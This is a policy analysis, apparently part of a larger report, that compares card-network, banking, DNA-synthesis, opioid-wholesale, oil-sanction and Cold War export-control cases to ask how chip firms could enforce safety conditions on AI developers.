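On 4 December 2020 the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof described videos of rape and child abuse on Pornhub, one of the world's most visited websites, where anyone could upload a video without proving who they were. Campaigners had been pressing the site for months. That September, the anti-pornography group Exodus Cry helped gather two million signatures for a petition to shut it down, according to 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago*.

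Pornhub announced on 8 December that only verified users could upload videos. Two days later Mastercard and Visa stopped their cards from working on the site. On 14 December Pornhub took down every video from an unverified uploader, and its library shrank from more than 13 million videos to fewer than 5 million.

Few regulators have changed a website so much in ten days. The card networks were only partly responsible, because Pornhub also faced lawsuits, bad publicity and angry politicians in Canada, where its owner had its main offices. It changed its upload rule while the networks were still reviewing their business with the site, and deleted the old videos after they left.

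The deletions did not restore card payments on Pornhub. In August 2022 Mastercard (2022) still described its decision as a termination, and it also told banks to cut off TrafficJunky, the advertising business of Pornhub's owner. It said a court ruling the week before had revealed "advertising revenue outside of our view" that appeared to fund Pornhub indirectly. The ruling let a woman sue Visa over videos of her as a child that had appeared on Pornhub.

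Mastercard took 20 months to act against a second source of money, and did so within a week of a court suggesting that a card network might be liable. Pornhub survived because it gives most of its videos away and sells advertising. It also had little reason to make further changes to satisfy Mastercard, since no change seemed likely to restore its payments. A chip firm that wanted a developer to behave more safely would have to be willing to resume sales if the developer changed.

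### Mastercard's rules for everyone else

Mastercard then wrote conditions for the adult sites that it still served. Verdeschi (2021), in *Protecting our network, protecting you*, announced them on the company's website. Banks would have to certify that each seller of adult content had effective controls against illegal material. Sellers would have to:

- document the age and identity of everyone who uploads a video or appears in it, and the consent of those who appear;
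- review content before publishing it;
- resolve complaints about illegal or non-consensual content within seven working days;
- let anyone who appears in a video appeal for its removal.

The rules took effect on 15 October 2021, six months after the announcement. By then, payment processors had passed them on to merchants. CCBill told its merchants about the new duties in *Mastercard Standards for Security Rules and Procedures Update* (CCBill, 2021). CommerceGate told merchants to sign a written agreement with each person who supplied content and to make that person check and document the age of everybody depicted.

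A bank can check whether a site keeps identity records and has a complaints procedure without judging individual videos, so Mastercard did not have to watch any. Similarly, a cloud provider could certify that a large tenant has an outside auditor.

This kind of paperwork is hardest on small sellers. A performer with ten years of videos needs records for everyone who appeared in them, whereas a large studio has staff to keep such records. Schneps Media's *Advocates* reported that sex workers' groups called the policy financial discrimination, although Mastercard said the policy did not affect legal, consensual content. According to the Age Verification Providers Association, whose members sell age checks and so stood to gain from the rules, they also applied to dating sites and social media that let users post adult material. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2021), a campaign group,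 praised Mastercard for setting a standard for the payments industry.

There is little direct evidence on whether the rules reduced the amount of illegal material online. Research on similar interventions is mixed. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined what happened after MrDeepfakes, the main site for fake sexual images of real people, closed in 2025. Users moved to three other websites, each of which recorded more posts in a year than MrDeepfakes had in seven. The paper also cites research on two large sex-advertising platforms that closed in 2018, after Congress made such sites easier to sue. Within months there were more advertisements than before, and more people were visiting offshore sites beyond the reach of American law.

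Sellers who move to another payment system can still lose money. *Understanding eWhoring* (2019), a paper on fraudsters who sell stolen sexual images while posing as the person in them, cites a study of PayPal's action against people who sold attacks on websites. PayPal closed their accounts and they switched to Bitcoin, but their profits fell. Higher costs might be enough to change the behaviour of an AI company that has to compete, but would be less useful against a developer that would pay any amount to avoid being tested.

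### Operation Choke Point

The pressure on Pornhub came mostly from journalists and campaigners. In 2013 the US Justice Department itself had put similar pressure on banks, in a campaign against consumer fraud called Operation Choke Point.

Operation Choke Point's targets included online payday lenders, which make small, short-term and very expensive loans. NAFCU's *DOJ's "Operation Choke Point" Targets Banks' Indirect Relationships with Payday Lenders*, from a trade association for credit unions, explains how these lenders collected their money. The lender hired a payment processor, which had an account at a bank, and the bank gave the processor access to the network that moves money between American bank accounts. Prosecutors suspected some banks of letting processors take money that consumers had never agreed to pay.

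By December 2013 the Justice Department had sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment processors, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Operation Choke Point* (2014). A subpoena only demands documents, but a bank has to pay lawyers to answer it and may reasonably fear a lawsuit will follow.

The first lawsuit was against Four Oaks, a small bank in North Carolina. Delery (2014), a senior Justice Department official, told Congress that other banks had sent it hundreds of notices stating, under penalty of perjury, that their customers had not authorised withdrawals. Four Oaks settled for $1.2 million and accepted restrictions on its dealings with payment processors, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Hits First Bank Target*. It had earned about $800,000 in fees from the processor involved. The Intercept's *More Trump Populism* (2017) noted that the bank therefore lost money on the business,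 and called this rare in banking cases. CommerceWest, a California bank, also settled later. It denied that its staff had knowingly helped a fraud but conceded that the customer "deserved more scrutiny", according to The Daily Signal's *Justice Department Takes Credit for Second Operation Choke Point Settlement*.

Consumer groups wanted the department to do more. Saunders (2015), testifying for several of them, told Congress that the operation stopped fraud and that many fraudsters could not take money from consumers without a bank's help. The operation also put pressure on lenders that state governments had trouble regulating, because some claimed that being on tribal land exempted them from state limits on interest. Suleyman made much the same argument for using Nvidia's market power to influence AI developers.

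The operation's critics mostly worried about businesses that had done nothing wrong. The House committee reported that many lawful companies received notices that their banks were closing their accounts. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, had published a list of high-risk merchants that included payday lenders and ammunition dealers alongside Ponzi schemes. In American Banker's *Critics, Supporters Spar Over Aim and Effect of Choke Point*, a critic named Shaul called the list a matter of regulators' "taste and preferences". A supporter of the operation replied that prosecutors sent subpoenas only when they had evidence of both fraud and complicity by a bank or processor.

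Both descriptions may be accurate, because a bank could worry about subpoenas without having received one. Suppose an account earns a bank $5,000 a year and answering a subpoena would cost $100,000. A bank that cares only about money will close the account if keeping it adds more than 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a subpoena. It need not believe the customer is dishonest, and investigating the customer could cost more than the account is worth.

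Chip firms would face the same temptation. Nvidia would have good reason to check a cloud provider that spends billions of dollars, but refusing a university's order for 50 chips might be cheaper than checking whether the university met a safety rule. A threshold like the one in the November remote-access rule would avoid this.

The House Oversight Committee's *FDIC and Operation Choke Point* (2014) did more political damage. It quoted emails in which senior bank examiners wrote that they "literally cannot stand payday". One official insisted that letters to Congress mention pornography whenever they discussed payday lenders, to make the industry look unsavoury. The committee's Republican majority was hostile to the operation, and the FDIC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had played an inconsequential part in it. Still, the emails gave critics good grounds to argue that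 some officials wanted to get rid of a legal industry as well as prevent fraud.

The Justice Department ended Operation Choke Point in August 2017, under the first Trump administration. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Operation Choke Point Terminated* (2017) reports that the department still credited the operation with uncovering crimes.

### The reaction: fair access to banking

Opponents of Choke Point continued to cite it long after the operation ended. In August 2025 President Trump cited it in an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025), as an example of regulators pushing banks to drop lawful customers. The order gave bank regulators 180 days to remove from their guidance "reputation risk", the idea that a customer could harm a bank by making it look bad. Examiners could apply this idea to almost any unpopular business.

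The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already started deleting references to reputation risk in March 2025, and the Federal Reserve and the credit-union regulator took similar steps, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FDIC, OCC Adopt Debanking Final Rule* (2026).

The OCC and the FDIC made the change binding in April 2026 with *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (Federal Register, 2026). Since June, neither agency has been allowed to require, instruct or encourage a bank to close an account because of the customer's political or religious views, or solely because the customer's lawful business is politically unpopular. The agencies reported that examiners' warnings about reputation risk had not helped predict which banks would fail. They also conceded that they had never been able to explain clearly how a bank should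 measure the risk. The rule binds only the regulators, not banks, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk* (2026).

None of this applies to chips. But a campaign that lasted about four years and produced two well-known settlements helped bring about a much broader ban on informal pressure. If BIS officials quietly pressed Nvidia to drop developers they disliked, a later administration might bar them from pressing even for reasonable conditions.

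The executive order also calls for decisions that rest on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses", a standard that a safety rule could meet. A chip firm that refused a developer for failing to hire an outside tester would have an objective reason specific to that developer. If it refused every company that published its model weights, it would repeat the mistake in the FDIC's list, which treated all the businesses in a category alike.

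### When does persuasion become coercion?

American officials may try to persuade a company to stop serving a customer, but the First Amendment, which protects free speech, forbids them to coerce the company in order to silence that customer. The leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned a book wholesaler.

Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people's morals. The commission sent distributors lists of "objectionable" books and magazines, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. It also sent the lists to the police. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 such notices. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done in response. To avoid a court case, Silverstein stopped filling orders for the listed titles and sent his staff to collect unsold copies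 from shops.

The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, and the state argued that the commission only gave advice. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the commission had set out to suppress the books and had succeeded. The state admitted that several of the listed publications were not legally obscene. A publisher could have defended them in a criminal trial, but Silverstein withdrew them before any judge saw them. The Court still allowed law enforcement officers to consult distributors privately if the officers genuinely meant to help distributors obey the law.

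Six decades later, the Court applied the same principle to insurance. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. Her department was investigating Carry Guard, an insurance programme for gun owners that was endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA) and broke state insurance law. In February 2018, after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's. The NRA alleged that she offered to overlook other violations at Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. Carrier Management (2024) reports the allegation that she would enforce the law only against insurers with NRA ties and "ignore other syndicates writing similar policies". She also wrote to banks and insurers, urging them to consider the reputational risks of dealing with gun groups.

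In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the Constitution allowed Vullo to criticise the NRA and punish real violations of insurance law, but not to use the threat of punishment to make insurers help her suppress the NRA's advocacy. The NRA still had to prove that she had done this. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) stresses that the justices were reviewing a dismissal, so they assumed that the NRA's version of events was true.

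Lower courts commonly consider four factors when they separate persuasion from coercion, as the Congressional Research Service explains:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory power over the company;
- whether the company took the message as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

No single factor decides a case. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in a separate opinion that the list of factors should not distract courts from whether the official had coerced somebody to suppress speech.

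The NRA did not win damages, because in July 2025 the Second Circuit held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2025) that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless the law was already clear when they acted. The judges thought it had not been clear in 2018 that regulatory action over a third party's ordinary business could violate the NRA's freedom of speech. Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025) quotes them on the "markedly attenuated link" between such action and the NRA's speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

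As a result, no trial has established what Vullo said to Lloyd's. An official who did today what she allegedly did would probably find it harder to claim immunity, because the 2024 ruling is now precedent. Immunity from damages also doesn't prevent a court from ordering an official to stop.

A BIS official who pressed Nvidia to cut off a developer would easily meet the factor about regulatory power. The outcome would depend mainly on the official's reason for doing so. The last column of the table is a judgement about how courts would apply the two rulings.

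| What the official does | Likely result under *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* |
| --- | --- |
| Gives a speech urging chip firms to sell only to developers that accept outside tests | Lawful persuasion |
| Offers Nvidia faster licences if it drops a developer that campaigned against an AI bill | Unconstitutional if the developer can prove it |
| Threatens Nvidia's licences unless a customer changes its chatbot's political answers | Probably unconstitutional |
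| Threatens Nvidia's licences unless a customer tests its models for help with biological weapons | A weak free-speech claim, but a court may find that BIS exceeded its powers |
| Issues a regulation, under a law passed by Congress, that requires those tests | Little risk from these cases |

Testing a model for dangerous abilities looks more like inspecting a product than censoring an opinion, although a developer might argue that its model's answers are speech. An official who singled out a company that had criticised the government would have trouble convincing a judge that safety was the reason. Foreign developers would have weaker grounds to sue, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

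*Bantam Books* points to another drawback of oral conditions. A developer can challenge a published regulation in court, but it may never find out that an official in Washington phoned its chip supplier.

### Steam and itch.io

These limits apply to officials but not to private campaigners. In 2025 an Australian group, Collective Shout, showed how quickly a campaign could work through payment firms. It complained to Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, about games with themes of rape and incest, and got no reply. On 11 July it published a letter asking Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and three other companies to stop processing payments for any platform that sold such games.

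Four days later, Steam began requiring developers to meet the standards of payment processors and banks, and it banned "certain kinds of adult content", as 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* reported. Developers could not tell from that phrase which games were allowed.

The smaller shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search on 23 July without warning their creators. Notebookcheck reported that this affected more than 20,000 titles. The company explained in *Update on NSFW content* (2025) that Steam could remove particular games because it approves every product page, whereas anybody can publish on itch.io and its staff could not quickly sort through more than two million pages. It added that, as a small company, it had "limited ability" to push back, and that losing PayPal would stop it from paying many of its creators.

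The evidence behind the campaign was poor. Collective Shout counted almost 500 games tagged for rape or incest, but Steam's players assign those tags, sometimes as a joke. The group would not show its research to 404 Media or name any of the games except *No Mercy*. Itch.io also hid games that dealt with difficult subjects but had no sexual content, according to a teacher of game design in 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*.

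It was also hard to find out who had made the decision. Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and said that it allows all lawful purchases (*Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content*, Mastercard, 2025). Steam's owner, Valve, replied that it had offered to sell only legal games but that payment processors had refused, citing a Mastercard rule and the risk to Mastercard's brand (*Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content*, GamingOnLinux, 2025). Stripe blamed its banks and said that the card networks generally support adult content (*itch.io to reindex free adult content*, GamingOnLinux, 2025).

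All these statements could be true. Mastercard may have only reminded its banks of a broad rule. A bank or processor that is unsure what the rule forbids will apply it strictly, because being too lenient could get it removed from the network, while refusing an acceptable sale loses it only a small fee. Creators then have nobody to appeal to. The same could happen if Nvidia told cloud providers to serve only "responsible" developers without saying what that meant.

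At the end of July, itch.io began restoring adult games, but only free ones. Creators who wanted to return had to tick a box that turned off payments, according to Engadget's *Itch.io starts reindexing free NSFW content*.

The payment firms soon came under the opposite pressure. In March 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, wrote to the heads of PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard, warning that the firms could face an investigation if they denied service in a way inconsistent with their own terms or with customers' reasonable expectations. The letters concerned political and religious views rather than games, but they criticised "overzealous activists" as well as officials. A chip firm could reduce a similar risk by putting its safety conditions in its contracts before it refused any customer.

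### Why some of the pressure worked

The 2021 Mastercard rules came closest to what supporters of conditional sales want. Sellers knew what they had to do, banks could check most of it from records, and a site that complied could keep taking card payments. Pornhub made a bigger change, but Mastercard could no longer use the prospect of payments to ask for more once it had left for good. The conditions on Steam and itch.io were so vague that companies removed or hid far more than anyone had shown to be harmful.

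Choke Point worked best when prosecutors had evidence against a particular bank. Four Oaks had ignored hundreds of complaints, and few people defended it. Most of the backlash was about lawful customers that had lost their accounts even though no court had found that they had done anything wrong. A government that wanted a chip firm to refuse careless developers would need to define carelessness just as specifically, preferably in a law.

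Payment firms also had little to lose by carrying out their threats, because an adult website or a payday lender brings in a tiny share of a card network's or large bank's revenue. No middleman in these cases gave up one of its largest customers, as Nvidia might have to.

Merchants also could not easily replace a card network that refused them. Shoppers choose which card to use, so a website that lost Mastercard would lose sales to customers who did not also carry a Visa card. Mastercard could therefore set its 2021 rules without waiting for Visa, whereas a developer that Nvidia refused could turn to Google's chips.

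## What happened when regulators worked through suppliers, insurers and distributors?

Companies that sell or insure goods, unlike card networks, often earn a good deal from the customers that worry regulators. Governments have still tried to hold such companies responsible for what their customers do. Examples include makers of synthetic DNA, American drug wholesalers, ship insurers and exporters of machine tools. DNA synthesis is the closest match to conditional chip sales, because the aim is to prevent a rare catastrophe and nearly all the customers are harmless.

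### DNA makers that check their orders

Biologists order DNA online by sending a company the sequence of chemical letters they want, and the company makes the DNA and posts it to them. A small number of sequences could help somebody build a dangerous virus. In 2002 scientists in New York State made live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and in 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a short piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London.

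*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that companies selling synthetic DNA began to screen orders before any government told them to, partly because they wanted a say in future regulation. In 2009 five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Members agreed to compare every order with databases of known pathogens. If an order matches, a human expert accepts it, refuses it or asks for more information about the customer. Members also keep records for eight years, and they don't sell DNA from regulated pathogens to a reseller unless they can identify the final user. A chip firm would need a similar rule about final users when it sells to server makers and cloud providers.

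Competition nearly weakened these checks at the start. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check that compared orders with a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep up to date. Critics said it was less effective than what many companies already did, and the two firms withdrew it within months. Cost pressure remains, because the price of DNA keeps falling but the cost of experts does not. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, warn that companies that screen may lose customers who want fast delivery and few questions. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* names cost as a major barrier to wider screening, although it cites a cost of only £0.95 per order for checking that a customer has a legitimate reason to buy.

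Nobody knows how much of the world's synthetic DNA goes through these checks. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the American research consortium EBRC, reports the IGSC's own estimate that its members have about 80 percent of global capacity. It adds that a significant amount of synthetic DNA probably comes from companies that screen badly or not at all.

### Using the buyers' money

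The US government pressed DNA companies to screen orders by putting a condition on its research grants, rather than by ordering every company to do so. Under the White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024), researchers with federal life-sciences money would have to buy from companies that screened. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute had pointed out that such researchers were a very large share of American customers, so a company that wanted their business would have a strong reason to comply. Washington has much less power of this kind over Nvidia, because it buys only a small share of the company's chips.

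Companies had to screen orders, check anyone who bought a worrying sequence, report suspicious purchases and keep records for three years, but they certified their own compliance. Two agencies were supposed to develop standards and stress tests. Neither had finished by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework.

The purchasing requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within about three months, but they took 18 months. Epstein and colleagues found that researchers were meanwhile confused about which rules applied, because the 2024 framework had replaced earlier voluntary guidance without clearly cancelling it.

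The White House finally published the new policy on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, describes a much stronger system. Suppliers must screen every order for DNA of 50 letters or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. NIST will send test orders to see whether the checks work. New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must not run any job that verified software has not authorised.

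A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university, so universities have good reason to police their own purchasing. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy still leaves out anyone who doesn't take federal money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes several biosecurity experts who welcomed the policy but saw other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried that a buyer could split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, so the many already in use remain a risk. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its new job in time.

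The government will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Honest researchers need the list, but it also helps a privately funded criminal work out which companies to avoid. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want policies that leave would-be attackers unsure which companies might let an order through. Their organisation, the funder Sentinel Bio, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030.

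Even if 80 percent of companies screened orders, a buyer who tried five companies at random would have a 67 percent chance of finding at least one that didn't. Companies therefore need to report the orders they refuse. The 2026 policy requires verified screeners to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

### How well does DNA screening work?

In the best-known test, in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments related to the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of the 38 companies they tried were willing to supply them. Twelve of the 38 belonged to the IGSC. The consortium called the test misleading, saying that its members knew the orders came from well-known MIT laboratories and had checked both the customer and the sequences correctly. This defence is reasonable, since none of the fragments was itself identical to a regulated sequence,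 but it also means that the companies gave a lot of weight to the customer's institution.

Results for the software are better. In October 2025 a team that included Microsoft scientists showed that AI tools for designing proteins could produce sequences that some screening programs missed. The team then helped write a patch, and the patched programs flagged 97 percent of the malicious orders. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz 2026) tested four patched programs on short fragments of such sequences. Two reliably recognised fragments of 50 letters, and upgrades improved the other two.

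These tests measure whether companies and programs catch bad orders, but they can't measure how many attacks screening has prevented, because such attacks are so rare. Conditional chip sales would have the same problem. Regulators could still learn a lot by sending fake orders, as NIST plans to do.

The industry mostly wants stricter law. A Senate bill from January 2026 would require every company that sells synthetic DNA in the United States to screen, whoever the buyer is, and the House has a similar bill. NTI says major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market, including their cheaper competitors. Researchers, security experts and former White House officials make the same demand in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The European Union is considering its own legal duty to screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026)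 argues that foreign companies may adopt American standards anyway to keep selling to American customers.

### Opioid wholesalers

DNA companies volunteered to check their customers, while American drug wholesalers were legally required to check theirs for decades and did it badly for most of that time.

A 1971 federal regulation required wholesalers to design a system to spot suspicious orders of controlled drugs and to report them. These included orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that departed substantially from a normal pattern. In 2006 and 2007 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) reminded wholesalers that they also had to stop such orders, at least until they had looked into them. Three companies, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, supplied well over four-fifths of the market, so the DEA had only a few firms to watch closely.

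Over two of those years, wholesalers sent nearly 9 million hydrocodone pills to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. That is about 30 pills a day for every resident. McKesson's warehouse in Aurora, Colorado, handled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious. The company had paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle earlier claims that it failed to report suspicious orders.

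The regulation set no numerical threshold for "unusual". Wholesalers set their own limits for each pharmacy and could raise them when a pharmacy asked. They also earned money on every order they approved, and sales staff often helped decide whether to keep a customer.

A pharmacy could also split its purchases between wholesalers so that none of them saw the total. The DEA could see the total because wholesalers had to report their sales of the most dangerous drugs to a central database, but the agency made poor use of the data and shared little of it. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the DEA's national database of suspicious orders held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and wholesalers. Most companies had sent their reports to local DEA offices, which generally didn't pass them on.

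Punishment came late and was small for such large companies. McKesson paid $150 million in 2017, less than 0.1 percent of its annual revenue, although it also had to suspend sales of controlled drugs from four warehouses. Congress had made it harder in 2016 for the DEA to suspend a company's licence in an emergency, but it partly changed course in 2018. It raised the maximum fine for each unreported order from $10,000 to $100,000 and told the DEA to let wholesalers see how much a pharmacy was buying from other suppliers.

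Lawsuits by states, cities and counties had more effect. In 2022 the three big wholesalers finalised a settlement worth up to $21 billion over 18 years. They agreed to:

- stop suspicious opioid orders as well as report them;
- keep sales staff out of decisions about which orders are suspicious;
- cut off pharmacies that show particular signs of diversion;
- pay for an independent clearinghouse that combines the three companies' data.

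The clearinghouse is the most useful idea here for chips. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, proposed something similar for DNA in 2004, to spot related orders at different companies. An AI developer that rents from four cloud providers could also stay below a threshold at each one, and only a shared record would show the total.

It is hard to say how much the settlement achieved, because opioid prescribing had already been falling for a decade. American pharmacies filled about 81 opioid prescriptions per 100 people in 2012 and about 43 in 2020. Doctors had become more cautious, and states had closed many of the clinics that sold prescriptions. Pharmacists have since complained that wholesalers' secret limits block ordinary orders, including some for drugs other than opioids. The secrecy makes sense, because a pharmacy that knew its limit could order just below it.

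Even as opioid prescriptions fell, American deaths from opioid overdoses rose from about 23,000 in 2012 to more than 80,000 in 2021, mostly because illegal fentanyl had taken over the market. Pharmacies couldn't easily do without the big wholesalers, but people addicted to opioids could buy from dealers. A condition on chip sales could fail similarly if it made the leading developers more careful while dangerous models spread from elsewhere.

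### The oil price cap

In December 2022 the G7 countries, the EU and Australia tried to reduce Russia's oil income without taking its oil off the market. Their companies could ship, insure or finance Russian crude bound for other countries, such as India and China, only if the buyer paid no more than $60 a barrel. tu.no's *EU låser oljepristaket i ny sanksjonspakke mot Russland* explains that companies that help sell the oil above that price risk sanctions. The threat looked powerful because a group of mostly European insurers covered about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going shipping.

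An insurer doesn't normally see what a refinery pays for a cargo, so the governments based each company's duties on what it could know about the price. Traders had to keep invoices that showed the price. Banks and shipping agents had to ask for price information where they could. An insurer could rely on an attestation, a signed statement from its customer that the oil had sold within the cap. If the statement was false, an insurer that had kept it and acted in good faith would not be punished.

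At first a shipowner could give its insurer one statement for the whole policy year. From early 2024, companies further from the sale needed a new one each time a tanker loaded. But false statements were still hard to tell from true ones. A seller could also hide part of the price in other charges. If it billed $59 a barrel for the oil and $20 for shipping that really cost $10, it effectively received $69 for the oil, while the oil invoice looked legal. The governments responded by letting insurers and others demand an itemised list of those other costs.

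The sanctions hurt Russia at first. In early 2023, its main export crude sold for about $30 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a think tank in Helsinki, estimated that the sanctions cost Russia €34 billion in export revenue in their first year. It is unclear how much of that the cap caused, because the EU banned most seaborne imports of Russian crude the day the cap took effect, and Russia had to find new buyers quickly. By the second half of 2023, the discount had shrunk and the oil was selling for more than $60 a barrel.

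Russia avoided the cap mainly by ceasing to use Western services. Buyers with obscure owners collected old tankers, known as the shadow fleet, and insured them outside the West or barely at all. By mid-2024 these ships carried around 70 percent of Russia's seaborne oil, according to the Kyiv School of Economics. Buying the tankers made financial sense. If an old tanker costs $40 million and carries 700,000 barrels, and avoiding the cap earns an extra $15 a barrel, each voyage brings in $10.5 million more. Four voyages would cover the purchase price, before running costs.

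In September 2025 the EU and Britain lowered the cap to $47.60, while the United States kept it at $60. The EU also began adjusting its cap automatically to stay 15 percent below the average market price. When oil became more expensive in 2026, that formula would have raised the cap, so on 23 July EU governments froze it at about $44 for a year. Primorske novice's *Ocene EU* (2026) reports an estimate from unnamed EU officials that the freeze will deprive Russia of €3.5 billion. That figure is probably too high if most Russian oil still travels on ships that ignore the cap.

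The EU's 27 governments were slow to agree on new sanctions against Russia. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU locks in oil price cap in new Russia sanctions* reports that they overcame the last obstacle by giving Greece, which has a huge shipping industry, an exemption for companies that carry Russian liquefied gas from the Arctic. The EU had also planned to ban maritime services for Russian oil, but Euronews' *How the EU's maritime services ban ended in limbo* (2026) reports that the plan was stalled in August.

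Ukraine's allies are now trying to restrict the shadow fleet itself. On 4 December 2026 France and Britain brought about 40 countries together in Paris to discuss penalties for anyone who provides flags, insurance or port services to ships taking fuel to Russia, according to MarineLink's *Ukraine Allies Weigh Sanctions on Oil Shipments to Russia* (2026). Russia has started to need imported fuel because Ukrainian drones have damaged many of its refineries.

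### Toshiba, Kongsberg and CoCom

Like the oil cap, the West's Cold War controls on technology depended on a group of governments with different interests. From 1950 the United States and its allies agreed on common lists of what not to sell to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which had 16 members by the 1980s. CoCom had no treaty or inspectors, and each government licensed and policed its own exporters.

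A Soviet buyer therefore needed to find only one country whose officials didn't look closely. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half-owned by Toshiba, delivered large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. The machines were precise enough to cut quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that guided the machines.

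CoCom's rules clearly barred the sale. Toshiba Machine got an export permit by describing the machines as a simpler type it could legally sell, and Kongsberg misled Norwegian officials about its computers in much the same way. Neither government sent an expert to inspect the goods.

CoCom learned of the sale in December 1985, when a former employee of a Japanese trading company that had helped arrange it wrote to CoCom's headquarters in Paris. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and believed its denials. They opened a serious investigation only in 1987, after heavy American pressure. The Norwegian police then found that Kongsberg had also supplied computers for machines that companies in several other Western European countries had sold to the Soviet Union.

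Toshiba Machine had sold the first four machines for about $17 million. A Tokyo court fined it 2 million yen, about $16,000, which was roughly a thousandth of the sale price, and gave two of its executives suspended sentences. The time limit for prosecuting some of the offences had already run out.

Washington could make a much bigger threat, because Toshiba sold about $2.5 billion of goods a year in the United States, almost 150 times the value of the sale to Leningrad. In June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to bar Toshiba and Kongsberg from the American market for at least two years, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. But American computer companies relied on Toshiba's parts and lobbied against a full ban. The law that Congress passed in 1988 barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's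 trading subsidiary for three years, while the parent companies lost only federal contracts, with exceptions.

The pressure changed the allies' behaviour. Japan lengthened prison terms for illegal exports and hired more inspectors, and Norway passed a new export control law. But it was too late to get the machines back. How much they helped the Soviet navy is still disputed, because its submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived.

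### Comparing the four cases

The table compares the cases on four features that affect whether a seller can police its customers. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Case | Number of suppliers | Clarity of the condition | Quality of checking | How easily could buyers go elsewhere? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA synthesis | Many, though IGSC members have about 80% of capacity | Clear for known pathogens, unclear for disguised or new sequences | Uneven, and companies certified themselves until 2026 | Easily, to a company that doesn't screen |
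| Opioids | Three dominant wholesalers | Vague | Poor until the settlement | Pharmacies with difficulty, drug users easily |
| Oil price cap | One main group of insurers | Very clear | Poor, because it relied on signed statements | With difficulty at first, then easily |
| Machine tools | Few makers, in several allied countries | Clear | Poor, because officials trusted the exporter's description | Easily, if one ally was careless |

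Having few suppliers did not guarantee success. The opioid wholesalers were about as concentrated as AI chip designers are today, and they shipped millions of pills to tiny towns because they profited from each order and were rarely penalized for a mistake. A clear condition wasn't enough either. The oil price limit of $60 a barrel was easy to understand, but an insurer in London had no good way to find out what a refinery in India had paid.

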